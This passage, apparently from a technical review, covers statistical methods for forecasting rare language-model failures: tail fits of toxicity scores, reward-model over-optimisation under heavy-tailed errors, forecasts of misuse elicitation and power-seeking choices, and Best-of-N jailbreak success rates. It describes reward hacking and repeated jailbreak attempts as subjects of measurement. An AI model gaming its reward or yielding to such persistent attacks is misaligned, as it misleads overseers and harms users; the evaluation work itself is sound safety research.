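Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample. Raising the threshold also increases the number of prompts needed. At the 99th percentile, collecting 1,570 exceedances takes 157,000 prompts. Heavier tails require more exceedances. With tail indices around 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 exceedances per model.

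These figures apply to an ordinary significance test. Requiring separate intervals is stricter, because two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 2.77 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary test. Abhishek and colleagues note that checking whether intervals overlap is not a valid test of whether two models are equal. They instead resample the difference between the models, keeping each prompt's scores together. Zhou's models also shared their prompts, so the same method would have worked. However, the stricter rule roughly offsets the extra chance of a false positive from comparing six pairs.

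### A large gap from 100 exceedances

Before the main runs, Zhou ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts to see whether disturbing a model changes its tail. Adding random noise to Qwen's internal representation of each prompt seemed to make the tail much heavier. The tail index rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount. The generalized Pareto curve passed the fit test in every condition.

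With the threshold at the 95th percentile, each estimate rested on only 100 exceedances. The standard error of the gap was about 0.26, so the apparent effect was barely larger than one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the gap shrank to 0.009. The fit test could not have detected this error, because a sample can fit the right family of curves and still give a poor estimate of the tail index. Requiring separate intervals would have ruled out the pilot result, but a report with only the point estimates would have looked convincing.

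### Scores that cannot exceed 1

Detoxify's scores cannot exceed 1, so their true tail index cannot be positive. At the 95th percentile, however, the four models' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. A tail index of 0.907 is therefore implausible, even with the larger sample.

The high values come from the way the classifier produces its scores. It first computes an unlimited number ℓ and then squeezes it into a probability s between 0 and 1. The log-odds, or logit, recovers the original number:

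ℓ = ln[s/(1 − s)].

When s is small, s is close to e^ℓ. If the tail of ℓ is exponential with scale σ, the chance of a score above s is proportional to s^(−1/σ), which is a power law with a tail index of σ. Qwen's scores averaged about 0.003, and its worst tenth averaged 0.02, so this approximation holds for most of its exceedances. An ordinary exponential tail in ℓ with a scale near 1 would therefore look like a heavy tail in s with an index near 1.

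The power law stops fitting near the upper limit of the scores. Of Mistral-Nemo's completions above its 99th percentile, 14% scored over 0.9. The index fitted to those completions was −1.01, close to the value for scores spread evenly up to a limit. The model therefore appeared to have an extremely heavy tail at one threshold and a sharply limited tail at another.

Zhou converted every score to log-odds and fitted the curves again:

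| Model | Tail index of probabilities, 95th percentile | Fit test, p-value | Tail index of log-odds, 99th percentile | 95% interval | Fit test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | 0.080 | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | 0.020 | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | 0.004 | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.210 | 0.002 | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 | 0.25 |

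A p-value below 0.05 means the curve fits badly, so three of the four original fits failed and all four new ones passed. The higher threshold also made the test easier to pass, because a bad fit is harder to detect with a fifth as many exceedances.

The conversion fixes the fit, but it also changes which quantity's tail the index describes. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, got an index of −0.12 for wave heights in the North Sea and 0.11 for the squares of the same heights, which are proportional to the force on an oil platform. The two fits gave 14.7 and 16.3 metres for the wave height expected once in 100 years. Their theory also implies that taking logarithms turns any power-law tail into one with an index of 0.

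Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, s/(1 − s). If two models' odds followed power laws with different tail indices, both models would have a tail index of 0 on the log-odds scale, and the difference would move into the scale parameter σ. An index near zero is therefore partly a product of the conversion. The CVaR of the log-odds would still reflect the difference because it rises with σ, which is a good reason to compare CVaRs on that scale. However, equal tail indices on the log-odds scale do not show that the models' tails are equal on every scale.

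Neither scale necessarily measures harm. Detoxify's score is its confidence that a text is toxic, which can be high for mild insults. Among Mistral-Nemo's completions, a fictional death threat scored 0.9956 (5.4 in log-odds), a rant about a football club 0.9951 (5.3), and a description of passengers swearing at a driver 0.9978 (6.1). On the log-odds scale, the description of swearing therefore counts as clearly worse than the death threat.

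### One threshold out of five

Zhou compared all six pairs on the log-odds scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates and both criteria at the 97th percentile, with a gap of 0.139. No pair did so at any other threshold. An evaluator who tried several thresholds and reported only the best, or who happened to choose the 97th percentile first, would have published this result as a discovery.

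The pair failed the stability gate, but the paper's explanation does not match its numbers. Zhou writes that Qwen's tail index at both the 95th and 99th percentiles differed by more than 0.05 from its value at the 97th. The reported values at the 97th and 99th are 0.008 and −0.004, a difference of 0.012. Llama-3.1-8B's index changed by about 0.03 over the same range. The failure must therefore depend on the 95th percentile, where the paper gives the log-odds estimates only in a graph.

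The gate also rejects many sound results. Its upper comparison is between an estimate from about 900 exceedances and one from the largest 300 of them. For a tail index near zero, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(1/300 − 1/900), or about 0.047, even if the true index is the same at both thresholds. A model with a stable tail would therefore fail the gate about 30% of the time, and a pair of such models would fail about half the time. A wider tolerance at thresholds with less data would be fairer.

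Other methods deal with the choice of threshold more directly. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, test the fit at a series of thresholds, correct for the number of tests, and select the lowest threshold above which the fit is adequate. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* includes uncertainty about the threshold in the final interval, because relying on a single threshold misstates the uncertainty. Either method would make it harder for an evaluator to pick a favourable result.

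### How much the negative result shows

For the final comparison, Zhou used the 99th percentile, the only threshold at which the curve fitted all four models. Two models could be compared only if their means and CVaRs were equal within set tolerances, which ruled out five of the six pairs. The three pairs that included Mistral-Nemo missed both tolerances by a wide margin, and two others missed only the one for CVaR. The remaining pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, had tail indices that differed by 0.095, just below the required minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Doubling the tolerances would have added two pairs, whose tail indices differed by about 0.05, and halving them would have excluded every pair.

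Combining the two models' intervals gives a range of roughly −0.06 to 0.25 for the gap. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice the floor. Zhou accepts that the result means only "no effect ≥ floor detected" on the one available pair, not that no effect exists.

Zhou used simulated data with known tail indices to measure how often the two pass criteria detect a real difference. With about 1,500 exceedances per model, the criteria detected a true gap of 0.15 in 90% of trials and a true gap of 0.10 in about 46%. The lower rate arises because 0.10 is also the floor, so about half of the estimates fall below it. With no true gap, the false-positive rate was at most 4%.

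But only about 300 of 30,000 completions exceed the 99th percentile, so the final comparison had far less power than that and fell short of the 500 exceedances the sample-size gate requires. With 300 exceedances per model, the intervals separate only when the estimated gap reaches about 0.23, so the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 is about 6%. An 80% chance would require a true gap of around 0.3. The stability gate could not be applied at this threshold because its upper comparison would need a 101st percentile, which does not exist.

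Zhou had originally planned to use probabilities and the 95th percentile, and argues that the changes made the negative verdict conservative because each made the test less likely to find a difference. That would make a positive result more convincing, but it weakens a negative one, because a test that is less able to detect a difference provides less evidence that there is none.

Zhou also used a second scorer, Qwen2.5-3B, to rate how improbable each completion was, a score with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto curve failed the fit test for every model at all three thresholds, so Zhou did not compare the tail indices. Many of the highest scores belonged to stray computer code, website boilerplate and formatting errors. A single curve is unlikely to describe such a mixture, and improbable text isn't necessarily harmful.

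The three false positives are better supported than the conclusion about tail shape, and they are relevant to *ERRORQUAKE*, the study that reported different tails in models with equal error rates. Wang fitted DeepSeek-V3.2's tail to all 5,548 of its errors, from a severity of 0.5 upwards, but Ministral-14B's only to the 231 errors at 2.5 or above. When every model had the same threshold, 22 to 38 pairs differed at thresholds from 1.5 to 2.5, but only 2 differed at a threshold of 3. The two studies are compatible because Wang compared the slopes of exponential tails, which can differ between models that both have a tail index of 0, and matched the models on error rate but not on CVaR.

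### Tail shape in reward models

Tail shape can still matter when it is hard to measure. The clearest argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

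Suppose an answer earns a reward above t with a small probability q, and training raises that probability to a. This adds at least about a × t to the average reward, and the KL divergence from the original model is approximately a ln(a/q). If the tail follows a power law, q = t^(−3), raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 to the average, with a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003. A model can therefore earn a very high average reward from very rare answers while staying almost identical to the original. If those high rewards are errors, the model's answers are no better than before. With an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), both changes would have a divergence of about 10.

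Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty raises average quality without limit if the errors have a light tail and are independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Their definition of a heavy tail includes any tail that thins more slowly than every exponential. Some of these tails, including the lognormal distribution's, have a tail index of 0, so an index near 0 would not rule out the failure.

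To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, and the rewards looked approximately normal, which suggests a light tail. Its rewards for 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that making Llama do so 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible string, so a more dangerous one may exist.

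A light tail may not be enough to make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues point out that true quality fell in earlier experiments as optimisation continued, and they suspect that reward errors depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent. It finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but gives an example of over-optimisation when the error has a heavy tail.

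Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails because common open reward models still look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A penalty that gives more weight to large changes in an answer's probability prevented the collapse. Tail shape made a practical difference even though the transformation left the ranking of answers unchanged.

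*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses tail shape to decide how far to trust a reward model on each prompt. The method generates several answers, estimates how heavy the tail of their rewards is, and chooses among them more cautiously when the tail looks heavy. It outperformed fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests across a range of models. A rough estimate can be enough here because the method only has to choose better on average over many prompts, but ranking two models by tail index requires estimates precise enough to separate those two.

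## Forecasting rare misbehaviour from a thousand test questions

Comparing two tail indices can take thousands of exceedances per model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use only ten because they fix the tail index at zero in advance. They wanted to use a test of a few hundred queries, in which nothing had gone wrong, to predict how badly a model would behave over tens of thousands. Their "Gumbel-tail method" fits a straight line to the ten highest severity scores in the test and extends it.

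### Elicitation probability and the straight line

An ordinary test samples one answer to each query and records whether it shows a given behaviour. If none does, every query looks equally safe. But a language model's answers are partly random, so each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour. Queries with a p of 0.01 and 0.000001 will both probably pass a single trial, although the first is 10,000 times as likely to fail. An evaluator can measure p by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by computing the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence.

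The severity score of a query is ψ = −ln(−ln p). Halving −ln p adds 0.69 to the score, whether p rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.1. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. This is the exponential tail, with ξ = 0. The i-th highest of m test scores stands for a share of i/(m + 1), and least squares gives a and b from the ten highest. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

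ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Since −ln p = e^(−ψ), every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Jones and colleagues make three forecasts from this line. The worst-query forecast is the p that corresponds to ψₙ, roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level. They find it by reading the line in the other direction. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They calculate this risk by simulation, taking common values of p from the test and rarer ones from the line.

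Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% starts at p = 0.001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.01. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Extending the line means assuming that −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | −ln p of the worst query | p of the worst query | Chance of at least one bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
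| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | 99% |

The last column counts only the worst 1% of queries, so the true chance is somewhat higher. Among 10,000 queries, even the worst one gets a bad answer less than one time in 20, but about a hundred have a p above 0.001, and together they make a bad answer fairly likely. Only about one query in 47 million produces the behaviour more often than not. A developer could call the same model safe or unsafe depending on which of the three forecasts matters.

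### Tests on up to 90,000 queries

The main tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that tried to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution.

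| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean log error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean log error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log errors are in powers of ten, so a mean of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The forecasting method also has a bad tail, but this matters less than it might because most of the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

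Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's mean log error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal method's. With 100 queries, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the test and may not belong to the tail. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, cites a better figure, 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but for tests of 900 queries and deployments of 90,000.

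In a second set of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned one, such as seeking more power. The "queries" were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role. For single questions, the worst-query forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was less clear when Jones and colleagues combined each prompt's results over ten questions, because the log-normal fit then had a lower absolute error (0.056 against 0.073) but a higher log error.

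They also ran a smaller misuse test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled whole answers, which is closer to how people use a model. The forecast's mean log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had a p above 0.5 but a later one did, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time. That figure leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicted a p above 0.5 would get 100%.

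### Choosing between two query generators

Jones and colleagues made one direct comparison of two systems. A red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, can generate queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which writes better queries but costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. The red-teamer tests 100 to 1,000 queries from each generator and must then spend the whole budget on one generator. The right choice is the generator whose full batch contains the query with the highest elicitation probability.

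Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the right generator 63% of the time. Always picking the generator that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. If the settings were independent, this nine-point lead would be nearly three standard errors, but many settings probably share queries, which makes the evidence weaker. The forecasts did better when the choice mattered more. They were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues give no baseline for those cases, and one generator may have won most of them.

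The method may also be biased towards the cheaper generator. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be too high, especially over longer extrapolations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces much of this error to how the method plots scores. The method assigns the highest of m scores a share of 1/(m + 1), but on a logarithmic scale that score is rarer on average. The other top scores are also rarer than assumed, but by smaller amounts, so the line climbs too steeply.

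When the tail really is a straight line and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst score among 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment contains. When the deployment is ten times as large as the test, the factor is 2.2. If each generator supplies 500 test queries and the budget covers either 50,000 Haiku queries or 5,000 Sonnet queries, the forecast must extrapolate a hundredfold for Haiku but only tenfold for Sonnet, so the bias would usually raise Haiku's forecast more.

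Someone choosing which of two models to release would ideally compare both on the same queries and choose the one with the lower worst-case risk. Jones and colleagues did not test how often their forecasts correctly rank two models in this way.

### How two tails cross

In principle, the line can reveal a reversal that the test itself doesn't show. Write each system's line as ψ = c + s ln n. The system with the lower score in the test will have the higher one in a large enough deployment if its slope s is steeper. The lines cross when

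ln n = (c_G − c_H)/(s_H − s_G).

Let G be the model in the worked example. In a second model, H, the threshold for the top 1% of queries is only p = 0.00001, but −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in queries.

| | Model G | Model H | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the top 1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 | H |
| Worst of 1,000 queries | 0.010 | 0.003 | H |
| Worst of 10,000 queries | 0.046 | 0.056 | G |
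| Worst of 100,000 queries | 0.13 | 0.24 | G |
| Worst of a million queries | 0.26 | 0.49 | G |

The lines cross at about 6,000 queries. An evaluator who compares the worst results in a 1,000-query test would choose H, but G has the lower worst-query risk in any deployment of more than about 6,000 queries.

The slopes are hard to measure. With ten scores, even the best estimator has a standard error of about a third of the slope, and least squares does somewhat worse. The gap between G's slope and H's is then only 1.1 standard errors, so the fits would often give the steeper line to the wrong model. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 60 top scores per model. If only the top 1% of queries follow the line, that means testing 6,000 queries on each model, and a test that large already reaches the point where the two lines cross.

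The number of queries can also decide such a comparison. In an example from Jones and colleagues, Sonnet's line was both higher and steeper than Haiku's, but the forecast correctly favoured Haiku because the budget bought ten times as many Haiku queries.

### An interval for the forecast

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals and list them as future work. The standard error of the slope gives a rough 95% interval for the worked example. With the start of the top 1% held fixed, the forecast of 0.13 for 100,000 queries has a range of 0.013 to 0.38, and the forecast of 0.67 for a billion queries has a range of 0.10 to 0.93. They suggest that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. However, their worst-query tests never went beyond 900 times the size of the test set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million.

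These ranges assume that the line is exactly right. With the same scale, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03 if the tail index of the scores were −0.2, and 0.61 if it were 0.2. Ten scores are too few to rule out either value, because the standard error of an estimated index near zero would be about 0.32.

The case for an index of zero is mostly an analogy. During training, the logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Jones and colleagues reason that drawing more queries is also a kind of search, so the logarithm of −ln p might fall linearly with ln n. They also point out that extremes from many distributions have a tail index of zero. Their best evidence is that the forecasts were often close.

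Schwarzer and Niekum looked at the shape of the tail in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One of their scores was the probability that a reply begins with a harmful word, expressed on the same double-logarithm scale. When they forecast for ten times as many prompts as the test contained, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and far too high with 25,000. A tail that steepens and then flattens could produce this pattern. They suspect that the score approaches an upper limit, but their checks did not confirm it.

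An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described the method's tendency to over-predict as the "safety-favorable direction". The current version argues against relying on this bias as a margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. It is better to correct the bias, using the paper's exact formulas, and then add a deliberate margin. In a ranking of two systems, a bias that inflates one forecast more than the other is no safer than any other error.

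### Test queries and real users

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the test includes the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds, because a test can miss a rare kind of failure entirely.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using 11 open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They defined the risk as the probability that a reply starts with an offensive word. The typical forecast was too low for all 11 models at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, by factors of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

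This is a harsher test than the original. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the sample, and the reported factors come from whichever deployment size was worst for that model. An offensive first word is also a narrow measure of harm. But real users' prompts are more varied than those in the misuse tests, where one model wrote the queries from one instruction, and that variety may explain part of the difference.

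The slope depends on the queries as well as the model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line may reflect differences in how much harm the queries in a dataset invite more than variation in a model's answers. Comparisons between two models should therefore use the same queries.

A narrow set of queries can also make forecasting look easier than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts after measuring risk on 30% of 7,725 queries and predicting the highest risk among the rest, which served as the deployment set. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request appeared in both sets. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

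Even a small change in users can make a forecast less accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have extremes arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Testing it only on the mildest kind of attack and deploying it against the others raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

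Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each answer isn't drawing queries at random, so their thousandth query may be far worse than the worst of a thousand test queries. The forecast doesn't limit what such an attacker can achieve. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, which would pick up gradual changes in how people use a model but might be too late for a determined attack.

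Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to reduce the forecast error instead of changing the forecasting method, with a constraint that discourages the model from becoming riskier. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold and greatly lowered the highest leak probability. On toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three. Training on a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training. The same precaution makes sense when only one of two competing models has had this training.

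### Repeated attempts at the same request

A simple form of persistence is repeating the same forbidden request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many requests in a fixed set will eventually succeed. They extrapolate to more attempts at each request, rather than to more queries as Jones and colleagues do. Their forecast therefore depends on the opposite tail, the requests that a model almost never grants.

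Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes in n attempts then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which they fit to the observed counts by maximum likelihood. For large N, the share of requests that withstand all N attempts is approximately

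E[(1 − θ)^N] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. Their preferred forecast starts from the share R that withstood n attempts in the test:

R_N = R_n × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 30% of requests fail on all of 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Then the share that fails on all of 1,000 attempts is 30% × 0.1^0.3, or 15%, so the attack success rate rises from 70% to 85%. A simpler method treats each request's measured success rate as exact, so a request that failed 100 times out of 100 counts as impossible. That method always underestimates the attack success rate when many requests are hard but not impossible.

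Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. In five of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the true rate was above 98%, which left little room for error. These easy cases don't explain the improvement, because in the other seven the mean error was 2.3 points, compared with 17.2 for the simpler method.

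Their data also include a case in which ranking attacks by first-attempt success would have put the weaker threat first. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. It had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 its success rate was 93% to ADV-LLM's 75%, according to one of the judges.

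The results can also be used to compare the two target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. For each combination of attack and judge, the safer model is the one with the lower attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. The forecasts identify the safer model in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, they put GPT-4.1-mini ahead by 6.3 points when it was behind by 0.6. An error of a few points is unlikely to change the ranking when the models' success rates are far apart, but it can make a near tie look like a clear difference.

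Unlike Jones and colleagues, Feng and colleagues provide a confidence interval. For their preferred forecast, the interval covers the uncertainty in α but not the uncertainty in R_n or the chance that the Beta distribution is wrong. They also warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and may change if any of these changes.

The Beta distribution doesn't always fit the data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) used a version that allows for requests that never succeed, and for one target it gave a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts when the measured rate was 67%. The fitted curve could not match the two peaks in the data, where some requests succeeded almost every time and many others rarely did. Starting from the measured rate, as Feng and colleagues do, would remove that error at 100 attempts but not necessarily at 1,000. The fitting method matters too. *Efficient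 Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier method, which sorts success rates into bins, gives too much weight to the lowest rates.

Singh and Singh (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Suppose an evaluator tries each request once and 10% succeed. If every request has a 10% chance of success, nearly all will succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts, but if a tenth of them always succeed and the rest never do, the rate will stay at 10%. Testing more requests once each cannot distinguish these cases, but a second attempt at each would. Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per request generally leave a range of possible success rates for any larger number of attempts, however many requests the evaluator tests. Using a Beta distribution means choosing one value from that range by assumption.

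The width of the range varies greatly. Singh and Singh measured it on mathematics and programming problems that language models had tried 10,000 times each. With 16 tries per problem, the share still unsolved after 1,000 tries was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. With 64 tries, the uncertainty fell to about 3% on one set of mathematics problems and almost to nothing on another. Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100, as Feng and colleagues do, may therefore be fairly safe. Forecasting a million from 100 would depend much more on the Beta assumption.

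In one of the four cases, the Beta-Binomial forecast understated the share of problems still unsolved by a factor of at least 85. If the problems were forbidden requests, the forecast would have erred on the side of caution by overstating the attacker's success. In the other three cases, it overstated the unsolved share by at least 4.5% to 29%, which would have made the system look slightly safer than it was.

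## Counting rare arithmetic mistakes by sampling where they cluster

Each of these forecasts depends on a curve that the researchers chose. An evaluator who can find out where a model tends to fail can instead measure a rare failure rate by testing those inputs heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Kim and colleagues calculated that plain sampling takes 10 million queries to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 precisely. They tried the targeted method on school mathematics and presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer queries than plain sampling.

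### Failures that share a number

The test problems come from nine word problems in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions, with the names, objects and numbers replaced by blanks. In one, a farmer has x hectares of pineapples with k pineapples per hectare and harvests them every n months, and the model must say how many the farmer can harvest in a year. There are 9 possible values for x, 60 for k and 5 for n. With changes of name, fruit and unit of area, this template produces 81,000 problems. A formula gives the right answer to each one, so the evaluator doesn't need a judge. Under the reference distribution, every value of a blank is equally likely.

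Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem 4 to 24 times, and only its most common answer counted. This majority voting removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. If a model is right 90% of the time on a problem, its most common answer will almost always be right, but if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, its most common answer will usually be wrong. Gemini's failure rate on the pineapple problem fell from 0.87% with 4 votes to 0.13% with 8, but only to 0.095% with 16.

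The remaining failures were highly clustered. On the pineapple problem, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when x was 35. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures had a 1 for water in the ratio. In the printed example, the model needlessly converted cups into teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues measured how far the values of x and k in Gemini's failed problems departed from an even spread. With the most votes, this measure reached its maximum for both, so virtually every failure involved the same multiplication, 35 × 43. That pair appears in one problem in 540, and the model failed about one problem in 1,050, so it got roughly half of the 35 × 43 problems wrong. In the five answers that the paper prints, Gemini gave the product as 1,495 three times, 1,455 once and the correct 1,505 once.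 Nobody has explained why it gets this product wrong so often.

### Why reweighting recovers the original rate

Let P(z) be the probability of problem z under the reference distribution and f(z) the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate is

μ = Σ P(z) f(z).

Now choose another distribution, Q, that draws risky problems more often. Multiplying and dividing by Q(z) changes nothing:

μ = Σ Q(z) × f(z) × P(z)/Q(z).

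This is an average over problems drawn from Q, with each failure weighted by P(z)/Q(z). The evaluator can therefore draw N problems from Q, add up the weights of those the model fails, and divide by N. This estimate, called importance sampling, is correct on average as long as Q gives some probability to every problem the model might fail.

Suppose 1% of problems contain a risky number, and the model fails a fifth of those and none of the others. The true failure rate is then 0.2%. Let the sampling distribution Q draw risky problems half the time.

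| | Risky problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share under P | 1% | 99% |
| Share under Q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure, P/Q | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 draws from P | 2 | 0 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 draws from Q | 100 | 0 |

The 100 failures drawn from Q have a total weight of 100 × 0.02 = 2, and dividing by the 1,000 draws gives 0.2%, the original rate. The standard error is about 9.5% of the rate with 1,000 draws from Q, compared with about 71% with 1,000 plain draws. Plain sampling would need roughly 55,000 draws to be as precise.

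The weights can make the estimate unreliable if the model also fails on other problems. Suppose it fails on one in 10,000 of them, which raises the true rate to 0.21%. About 95% of tests with 1,000 draws from Q will contain no such failure, and their estimates will be slightly low on average. In the rest, a single such failure adds 1.98/1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, which nearly doubles the estimate. If Q drew other problems only 1% of the time, one failure would have a weight of 99 and add almost 10 percentage points. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to a model's answers rather than its inputs, calls this "under-coverage" and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures.

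### Learning where to sample

If every problem either always failed or never did, the best Q would draw only failing problems, in their original proportions. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly μ, and one draw would be enough. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing which problems fail. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for simulating rare events, approaches it in rounds. In Kim and colleagues' version, an evaluator follows these steps:

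1. Start with a Q that gives every value of each blank the same probability.
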